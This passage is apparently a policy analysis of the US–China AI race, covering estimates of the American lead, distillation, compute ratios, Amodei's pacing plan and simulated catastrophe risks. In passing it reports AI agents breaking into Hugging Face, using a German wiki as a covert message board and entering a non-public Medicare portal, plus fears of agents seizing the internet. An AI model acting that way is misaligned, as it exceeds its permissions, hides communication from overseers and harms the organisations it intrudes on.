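The assumption that could cause the largest error concerns AI that helps build better AI. Gan partly accounts for this. In his scenario, progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months at full speed, and the second half of that progress takes only about three months. A month's delay near the end therefore sets the leader back much further in capability than a month's delay at the start.

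Progress could accelerate more sharply than that. In the simplest model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), acceleration sustains itself only if a 1% improvement in the technology speeds up further discoveries by more than 1%, with the number of researchers unchanged. Past studies of software and AI algorithms suggest that this condition does not hold without additional feedback loops, such as AI systems doing some of the research.

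If those loops become strong enough, a leader that halts just short of that point gives up much more than a few months of ordinary progress. The follower's own research would also speed up as its systems improved. That would raise the overtaking threshold, so a speed that kept the leader ahead when the talks began might be too slow halfway through.

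## How much Chinese AI progress depends on American progress

Gan's example requires about four fifths of China's progress to come from the United States, and nobody has measured that share. Researchers have measured the raw lead many times, with different results. They have also gathered evidence on how Chinese developers learn from American ones and on how much compute each country has. This evidence narrows the plausible estimates of how fast China could progress alone, but the range is still wide.

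### The size of the lead

The table below gives the main estimates. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported the figure from Britain's AI Security Institute, and War on the Rocks, a national security publication, reported the one from Stanford University's AI Index. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, while closed models are available only through their developer's service.

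| Source | What it compares | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best US and Chinese models since 2023, on an index that combines many tests | 7 months on average (between 4 and 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and best open-weight models since January 2026, on the same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | US models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| NDTV, on the UK AI Security Institute | Closed frontier models and leading Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
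| War on the Rocks, on Stanford's AI Index | Best US and Chinese scores on Arena, where people pick the better of two answers | 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023 |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Publicly released models, drawing mainly on Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The Stanford figure looks the worst for the United States. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) summarised the Stanford report as suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage. But a percentage gap on Arena doesn't translate into months. Arena scores work like chess ratings. If the leader is rated around 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Many Arena questions are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, so the scores might not show a large difference on hard programming or hacking tasks.

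CAISI's results show that how far DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to trail American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, it came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model tested. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote, it scored 44% against 78%. DeepSeek's own report, which used tests that DeepSeek chose, put the model level with American ones that were about two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Outsiders can't check PortBench, but CAISI's approach is still harder to manipulate than letting a developer choose its own tests.

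Other private tests give similar results. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models almost twofold. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may use outside hosting companies that run the Chinese models badly.

The seven-month lead over China seems to have narrowed somewhat. Epoch AI's four-month figure isn't directly comparable, because it measures the lead over open-weight models and so leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max. But the best open-weight models in Epoch's data for early 2026 are Chinese, so on that index the lead over China can't have been larger than the lead over open-weight models. The narrowing may not extend to every skill, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that such models were six to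 seven months behind on cyber tasks.

All these figures are less exact than they look. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the model would have been eight months behind, and at the top it would have beaten every American model on sale when it was released.

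The lead also changes with release dates. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and ninth by mid-September. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap might grow to nine months. The best American model then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, though the index's method had changed in the meantime.

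ChinaTalk adds another two months to the estimated American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. A reasonable estimate of the lead in late 2026 is six to eight months for public models and perhaps a little more for internal ones.

### What Chinese developers get from American ones

#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers now teach their models difficult skills largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This takes a lot of compute. A rival can avoid using much of this compute by asking the finished model many questions and training on its answers.

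Chinese companies harvest the outputs of American models on a very large scale, if the American companies' reports are right. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These figures count what Anthropic judged to be harvesting, and they don't show how much of the material the companies trained on or what they gained from it. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw the practice, so it has a reason to present it as serious. China denies the accusation.

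Experiments confirm that training on a stronger model's output can work. Hindustan Times describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. But a small, weak model has far more to learn this way than a Chinese model that is only months behind the frontier. The same article notes that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is limited evidence that they were deliberately trained on American models' output, since the web is full of text from those systems and a developer could pick it up by accident.

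The most detailed estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese labs comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, as summarised by ChinaTalk. IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it infers that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, that distillation shortens the lead by 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the measured lead.

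ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs. It gets this figure by adding IFP's 6.5 months to the measured lead. Its author suspects that the true figure is larger, because IFP counted only distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

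Others doubt that the effect is this large or general. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. A lab can gain a lot in a skill if it has no training methods of its own for it, but most distillation is routine work, such as using a strong model to clean up existing data. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before restricting access to models.

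The next year may show more clearly how much distillation matters. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says that its testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. If distillation is worth half the lead, Chinese models should now begin to fall further behind. But ChinaTalk lists several ways around the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and the answers as training data. When Claude does programming work, its actions stay visible even if its reasoning is hidden. Any widening of the gap would also be hard to attribute to the defences, because the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time.

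#### Proven methods, training environments and published research

Copying a proven idea can be quick, because the second developer already knows that it works. In its article on labs with little compute, Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own. But nobody has worked out how many months this knowledge saves China as a whole.

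Chinese companies can also buy what American ones have paid to develop. Reinforcement learning requires environments, such as simulated software projects in which a model can practise and get a score. ChinaTalk reports that vendors often sell these more widely, and far more cheaply, a few months after the frontier labs have bought them at a premium. Environments matter more each year as labs devote more compute to the training that follows a model's initial training on web text. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this later training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026. Qian says that Chinese labs still buy specialised training data of this kind, though it is unclear how much of their progress comes from it.

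Anyone can read published papers and blog posts, and researchers who move take knowledge with them. The founder of Moonshot AI and Tencent's chief AI scientist came back to China from the United States. But such returns are the exception. According to research that Qian cites, 87 of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

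#### Espionage

The evidence on espionage is the thinnest, partly because successful spies leave little of it, and the estimates above do not rest on any documented theft. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, shares the AI Futures Project's concern about weak security at American labs, citing a 2024 RAND study. Still, a steady lag of about seven months suggests that so far nobody has stolen a frontier model and used it soon after it was finished.

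#### American chips

Chinese AI depends on American chips more than on any other physical input. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that favours slowing AI down, projects that about two thirds of Chinese AI compute will come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under export limits. Smugglers supply others, in one case by replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand.

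Renting is the largest channel. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there, and sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Since the recent curbs on renting, Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has delayed its releases for lack of chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. The total remains uncertain because companies have reason to hide smuggled chips, and the two-thirds figure is a forecast.

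Chips also differ from everything else in this list because an American pause would not cut off China's access to them. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped developing new models, Chinese companies would soon have nothing new to distil, but they could go on using Nvidia's chips.

### How much compute each side has

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. This includes each country's chips for serving customers as well as those for research. He puts the ratio between one leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5. If both labs had equally capable systems, he estimates that this would make the American lab's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the number of discoveries. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which is consistent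 with Gan's assumption that doubling the pace takes four times the compute.

Other counts give different ratios. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77% of total compute and China 12%, or about six to one. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, covered only high-end AI compute and found 74% and 14%, or about five to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one and growing. Part of the difference could come from growth, as American companies have spent heavily on data centres since these counts. Part could also come from how each source counts rented chips. A data centre in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents adds to China's total in a count by user but not in a count by location.

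Estimates of how much China depends on American progress vary with the compute ratio used. 80,000 Hours writes that the benefit of distillation in IFP's estimate is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This follows if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, worth about 13 months in total or 3.25 months each, so the 6.5-month benefit of distillation equals two doublings, or four times the compute.

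By the same arithmetic, a ratio of nine to one would give the United States a lead of about ten months without any copying, and the Federal Reserve's ratio would give about eight. The measured lead is six to eight months, so if the Federal Reserve's ratio is right, copying has shortened the lead by almost nothing. IFP's ratio may still be the right one, because it compares the labs that build these models. But IFP's conclusion that distillation closes half the gap depends heavily on that ratio.

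Comparing total compute may also overstate China's disadvantage in building a single strong model. RAND notes that American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. It argues that having less compute hurts China more by limiting how many approaches it can try and how widely it can offer AI services.

#### What could change the ratio

China would gain most from making better chips of its own. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China each year. The ratio of compute in use is only nine to one, because so much of China's compute is American-made. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC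 will need many years to catch up, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines and it can't sell them to China. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which should help China use its own supply but doesn't increase it.

China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Qian argues that this matters little for now because chips and memory are the bottleneck, and power can't replace them. It could matter later if China made less efficient chips in large numbers, because those chips need more electricity and China could power them more easily than the United States could.

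Several Chinese companies currently divide the country's compute between them. If the Chinese government merged all of it into one project, that project might have more compute than the leading American lab. On Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between the compute of the leading American and Chinese labs, this would happen if the leading Chinese lab now holds less than about 29% of the national total, which seems quite possible. However, Hindustan Times reports that America's tech giants individually have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, which would keep at least those companies ahead. A merged project would also need to link different kinds of chips in scattered data centres and take them away from paying customers.

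### Would China keep the same speed alone?

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to roughly two to three despite the restrictions on compute. Some people infer from the narrowing gap that China would advance just as fast without the United States, though the society's Center for China Analysis doesn't go that far. Most of the measurements above suggest a gap larger than two to three months, but it has not grown much even though China has far less compute, and copying may not fully explain this.

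Chinese researchers contribute many ideas of their own. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, a more efficient way for models to handle long texts, and *America First*, by mtslive, notes that American labs have adopted several Chinese techniques. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Copying American models' answers would not by itself produce that advantage. In August, the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the programming work that had made Anthropic rich.

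Most of this evidence shows that Chinese labs use limited resources well, not that they would advance as fast as American labs on their own. Many top researchers of Chinese origin work in the United States, where they make up 35.7% of top AI researchers, according to Qian. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find better algorithms faster than labs with more.

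Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade the company's AI division to distil outside models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation might close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which recounts this, adds that Chinese labs often take their goals, as well as their methods, from American products. One of its sources said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. If ByteDance's models keep up with those of Chinese rivals that distil, that would suggest that distillation matters less than IFP thinks, although ByteDance also has more money and chips than most of those rivals.

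The past three years can't show how much Chinese AI progress depends on American progress, because a follower that copies the leader and one that doesn't can stay the same distance behind until the leader stops. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, and Anthropic and Google kept releasing models, so Chinese developers always had an American company to follow.

IFP's estimate and Gan's example differ on how fast China would advance after catching up with a halted America. IFP's calculation implies that China, without distillation, would follow the American path about 13 months late but at the same speed, as long as its compute kept growing in step. After an American halt it would draw level within 13 months, which is close to Gan's 12. China would then continue at the old American speed under IFP's calculation, but at a fifth of that speed in Gan's example. A government that relied on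 the similar catch-up times would miss this difference.

China's own research may also be speeding up because of what it has copied. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is starting to help with AI research. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. If that is true and such models become much better at research, China could need American models less each year even if it kept copying them as much.

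## Slowing down alone, within the size of the lead

If the United States is six to eight months ahead and China relies partly on American models to keep up, the US government may not need to wait for an agreement before slowing its companies down. It could delay them by less than the length of the lead, use the time to make AI safer, and still be ahead when serious talks begin. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would have to slow down.

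### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the July break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved the same way could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

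He wants companies to continue training models but to take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders confirming that they have. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

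His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, nearly the same access as its own staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic has committed to this step alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support because parts of such an agreement are legally difficult.

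The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any such agreement to be either strongly verified or so limited that cheating would bring no existential military advantage. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He thinks a broad limit on the rate of AI development would be much harder to get, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous.

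Until then, the democracies would be slowing down alone, and Amodei insists that they stay ahead while they do. He wants a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, so he would combine pacing with tighter controls on China. The United States and its allies would stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, end smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad, and protect their models from theft and unauthorised distillation. He believes this could widen the lead over three to five years, and The Indian Express says he expects a wider lead to leave more room for negotiating limits later.

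He expects the danger within a year but the wider lead only in three to five years. In the meantime, the United States would have to slow down within its present lead, and Gan's equation gives a rough estimate of how much of that lead an extra year would use up. Suppose that American models would reach the critical level in a year at full speed. To get there a year later, the companies would have to work at half speed for two years. With the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time of Gan's example, they would still have about 40% of their original gap at the end, and could then halt for another seven months. To gain two years, they would have to work at a third of full speed for three years, which would leave 17% of the gap and allow a halt of less than four months.

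The United States keeps its lead in both versions only if about four fifths of Chinese progress comes from the United States. If China would advance just as fast alone, it would catch up after one year of American work at half speed, and the United States would have gained only six months.

Amodei had earlier signed a more cautious document, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes this as a request for preparation, not for a slowdown now. By the evening of 28 July, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the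 letter.

The signatories gave little support to slowing down alone. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to, which is why they wanted tools for slowing everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same view among AI developers, that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, thought the letter understated the danger. But more cautious people could sign it because it didn't commit them to a slowdown.

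### Limiting research or delaying releases

A government can slow its AI companies by limiting their research inputs, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate the work. Alternatively, it can let them develop models at full speed but make them wait longer before release, to allow more time for safety tests. ChinaTalk concludes that under limits on research the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it, while release delays would probably preserve the lead and might even widen it.

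A company that gives up half its research compute falls behind by much less than half, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, as the Institute for Progress's estimate implies, then halving the research compute of American labs would erase about half their measured lead, and cutting it to a quarter would erase all of it.

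Gan's model predicts a smaller loss. In it, cutting American compute to a quarter would only halve the leader's speed, and its lead in months would shrink by only about a quarter in the long run. The two results differ because the Institute for Progress assumes distillation is always worth 6.5 months, whereas in Gan's model Chinese developers gain less from copying as they get closer. If copying a model two months ahead is as useful as copying one six months ahead, a large cut in American compute would be much riskier than Gan's model suggests.

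ChinaTalk argues for release delays. If following American labs saves Chinese labs about six months, and American labs hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. This would affect them most in programming, where they seem to have relied most on American models. MiniMax's distillation of Claude focused on programming and accounted for roughly 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. Alibaba's campaign, reported in September, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks.

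Under Gan's equation, if Chinese developers learned only from released American models, a six-month delay in releases would look to them like a six-month halt in development. The gap between Chinese models and public American ones would shrink to 31% of its original size, then recover once releases resumed. But because the American labs would continue at full speed in private, the true gap would be 31% wider after six months. If the labs kept the six-month delay permanently, the true gap would eventually double.

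That is too favourable, because Chinese developers also learn from published papers, from people who change jobs and possibly from theft. A finished model would also spend longer inside a company whose security may not stop a foreign intelligence service. mtslive similarly speculates that American labs could coordinate to slow public releases without slowing their internal progress nearly as much.

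The US government has already delayed some releases. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models. ChinaTalk expects longer delays to cost American companies some revenue, though not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

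Release delays do little about the dangers that led Amodei to write his essay. They give testers more time to stop customers from misusing a model, but the labs could still use it to build the next one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack. ChinaTalk itself doesn't count release delays as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. A delay would also be a weak gesture in negotiations, since the Chinese government could not tell an American lab that had slowed down from one that was hiding its best model.

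Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead much less than either policy. Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2025 that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race with China by perhaps 1–2%. That estimate doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown. Astral Codex Ten also noted that most people who want a pause want one that binds China too.

### Whether the United States can afford it

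Parrack makes the fullest argument that a leading power can slow down without losing its lead. He accepts that pacing would make AI safer and asks what it would do to US national security. He considers measures such as capping research compute while companies continue to sell AI as before. He concludes that the harm to national security looks tolerable because the main American advantage is in compute, where the US leads by several years, rather than in models, where it leads by a few months.

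He suggests that pacing might not slow the United States down. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents used a German software wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about such activity. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. But this evidence comes from one company and supports only mild pacing. A company working at three quarters of full speed loses three months a year, roughly what OpenAI may have lost, while one working at half speed loses six.

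Parrack also thinks pacing would give the companies time to improve their security, and he considers the present lead unreliable unless they do. The time would help only if they used it, and he expects they would need government help.

Parrack's main argument is about research speed. With about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a leading American lab could match the Chinese lab's research with less than 30% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Or it could use twice as much research compute as the Chinese lab, which Parrack writes would let it grow its lead again after using some of it.

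This leaves out the help the Chinese lab gets from copying. In Gan's equation, a leader that only matches the follower's own research eventually loses its whole lead. Twice the research compute would make the American lab about 1.4 times as fast, by Parrack's estimate of how compute affects speed. If the two labs had been keeping pace before the slowdown, the gap would settle at a little under half its original size. An American lab could regain part of a lead it had given up this way, but not all of it.

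One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might combine all its compute in a single project while American companies can't. He replies that even if China put half its compute into research, each leading American lab could match that with a small fraction of its own. That seems hard to reconcile with his other figures. If a quarter of an American lab's compute equalled half of China's total, the lab would have twice as much compute as all of China. Its Chinese counterpart has 3.5 times less, so it would hold 57% of all Chinese compute, which is a lot for one company among several. A combined Chinese project could probably come closer to the leading American lab than he suggests.

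Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is moving slowly. NDTV reported in September that Trump was open to selling China some fairly advanced Nvidia chips and had not cracked down hard on smuggling in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on chips and on renting them abroad. But China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up with a halted leader in 4.4 months, instead of 12. So how much the United States can safely slow down depends on controls that the president might relax in a trade deal.

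The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. This could easily happen, because estimates of the lead differ by months and the government would learn of Chinese progress only after some delay. Parrack points out that even if the two countries' systems were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many, enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. That advantage is less reassuring if the United States falls behind, because many weaker systems may not be able to stop a better one.

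Whether such a loss would be permanent depends on how advanced AI is by then. At present, American labs could learn from Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, and use their greater compute to regain the lead. If AI were already doing most AI research, the country that moved ahead might improve its systems faster than the other could copy them, and could stop publishing them.

Other critics object to the whole idea. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reports that Trump wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said "the only one that is happy about it is China". These critics have a point, since even in Gan's example a leader that slows to half speed eventually loses nearly two thirds of its capability gap, and the follower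 offers nothing in return.

But China's foreign ministry rejected the call in Amodei's essay for tighter restrictions on China, and the state-backed newspaper Global Times accused him of a Cold War mentality. They objected to the controls rather than the slower pace, which suggests a problem for a government that wants to negotiate. The controls make it safer for the United States to slow down, but they also make the slowdown look like part of a plan to keep China behind, which gives China little reason to show restraint in return.

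In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. If a few months of Chinese leadership would do little harm, the United States could slow down by more than its lead without much risk. Amodei doesn't believe this, and nobody has tested it.

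### What slowing alone would do to the risk

Even if the United States kept its lead, the world would not necessarily be safer, because China would still be developing AI at full speed. Gan simulates this in an 18-month scenario that ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the simulation, both using a powerful model and training a stronger one are dangerous, and safety research reduces both dangers for all later models. If both countries race, the simulated probability of a catastrophe is 80%.

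If the leader pauses for 12 months and puts its research compute into safety, the probability falls to 29%. The leader's own systems account for 19 points of this and the follower's for 10. By Gan's formula, safety knowledge would grow at slightly more than twice its usual rate during the pause, which would reduce the danger at each later level of capability by about 89%. Almost all the benefit comes from this research, since the probability is still 71% if the leader pauses for a year but gives the freed compute to customers. This supports Amodei's insistence on using the time well.

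The 29% figure depends on Gan's strong assumption that once one country has AI that surpasses human scientists, the other country's programme stops being dangerous, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to intervene. If the follower carries on until it has such AI too, the 12-month pause leaves a 94% probability of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race, so the United States would have risked its lead for little gain in safety.

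Gan also assumed how much safety research reduces risk, choosing a value to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation based on safety assessments would cut the risk of full-speed development from 75% to about 40%. If the transition takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best one-sided pause begins after almost 15 months and leaves a 49% risk, compared with 87% in a race. A 12-month pause lasts as long as the follower needs to catch up, so the two are level when the leader restarts, and a mistake of a few weeks could lose the lead.

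Gan also simulates rules that would slow the leader without stopping it. Under a monthly risk ceiling, the leader slows just enough to keep the current danger below a limit and moves the spare compute to safety. Under a research lag, it may use only older models to help develop new ones. The other rules fix how much compute goes to research or safety. The last column of the table shows the shortest time the follower could have taken to catch up if the leader had halted at some point.

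| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if both programmes run to the end | Shortest catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% | 0 |
| Puts 5% of compute into research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% | 4.5 months |
| Raises safety to 25% of compute, taken from customers | 57% | 99% | 9.9 months |
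| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% | 3.9 months |
| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% | 1.5 months |

The risk ceiling and the research lag both make the world more dangerous than a race would, even though they make the leader's own programme safer. They slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most powerful. The follower, which has done less safety research, then builds systems that are just as powerful. Under the ceiling, the follower's share of the risk rises from 13 points to 47.

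This is uncomfortable for Amodei, because the risk ceiling is probably the closest of these rules to his idea that companies should take as long as safety requires. Companies would need more time as models became more dangerous, so American companies would slow down most when China was most able to close the gap. A government that could dictate the pace might do better with a fixed limit on research compute from the start. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already impose pacing with little setup time.

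Raising safety spending at the expense of customers cuts the risk from 80% to 57% without giving up any of the lead. But Gan's model leaves out the revenue companies would lose, which also pays for their next data centres.

Chip controls and measures against distillation would make a one-sided pause more useful. If the United States halved the rate at which Chinese developers learn from American ones, it could pause for up to 15.2 months instead of 12 without losing its lead, and the risk would fall from 29% to 18%. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would allow a pause of 13.5 months and lower the risk to 24%. These gains support Amodei's case for combining pacing with controls, and 15.2 months is within the extra year or two he hopes for. But Gan does not model what the controls would cost.

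If the Chinese programme would still be dangerous after the United States finishes first, its safety matters more than the length of the American pause. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause leaves a 94% risk if China learns about safety at half the American rate, but 62% if it learns at the normal American rate. If China learns at the slower rate but also adopts half of what the Americans discover, the risk is 47%. The United States could publish much of its safety research without waiting for an agreement, though some of it might also help Chinese developers build stronger models.

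## Negotiating while still advancing

The Trump administration is negotiating with China without asking American developers to slow down. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, that the two governments could discuss AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

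### The case for talking from ahead

A follower that sees the gap widening has a reason to settle before its position gets worse. If it refuses, the leader still has its lead and has lost only the time its diplomats spent negotiating.

Gan's payoffs support this up to a point. At a 40% risk of catastrophe, a follower that expects to gain half of the strategic control by racing would refuse any deal that gave it less than about 8%. If it expects to gain only 10%, it would prefer a deal that gave it no control (worth 0.7 to it) to a race (worth 0.04). So a bigger lead gets the leader much better terms, though a follower with such poor terms would also be more tempted to cheat.

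Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on the day of Bessent's interview, contains the fullest version of the argument. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 with much the same chip and distillation controls that Amodei later called for in his essay. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the American lead is large, because the lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. It also fears that a close race would push companies on both sides to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate.

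A lead of that size would be hard to get. In the simple version of Gan's equation, with a six-month lead and a constant American speed, the United States would have had to cut diffusion by a little over half in May 2026 for the lead to reach 12 months by the end of 2028, and by about nine tenths for it to reach 24 months. Chip controls alone would extend the lead only to about seven and a half months, even if they stopped China's own research completely, because Chinese developers would go on copying. Anthropic expects more from chip controls, partly because distillation itself takes chips and partly because the compute gap is growing, and the simple equation leaves out both effects. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

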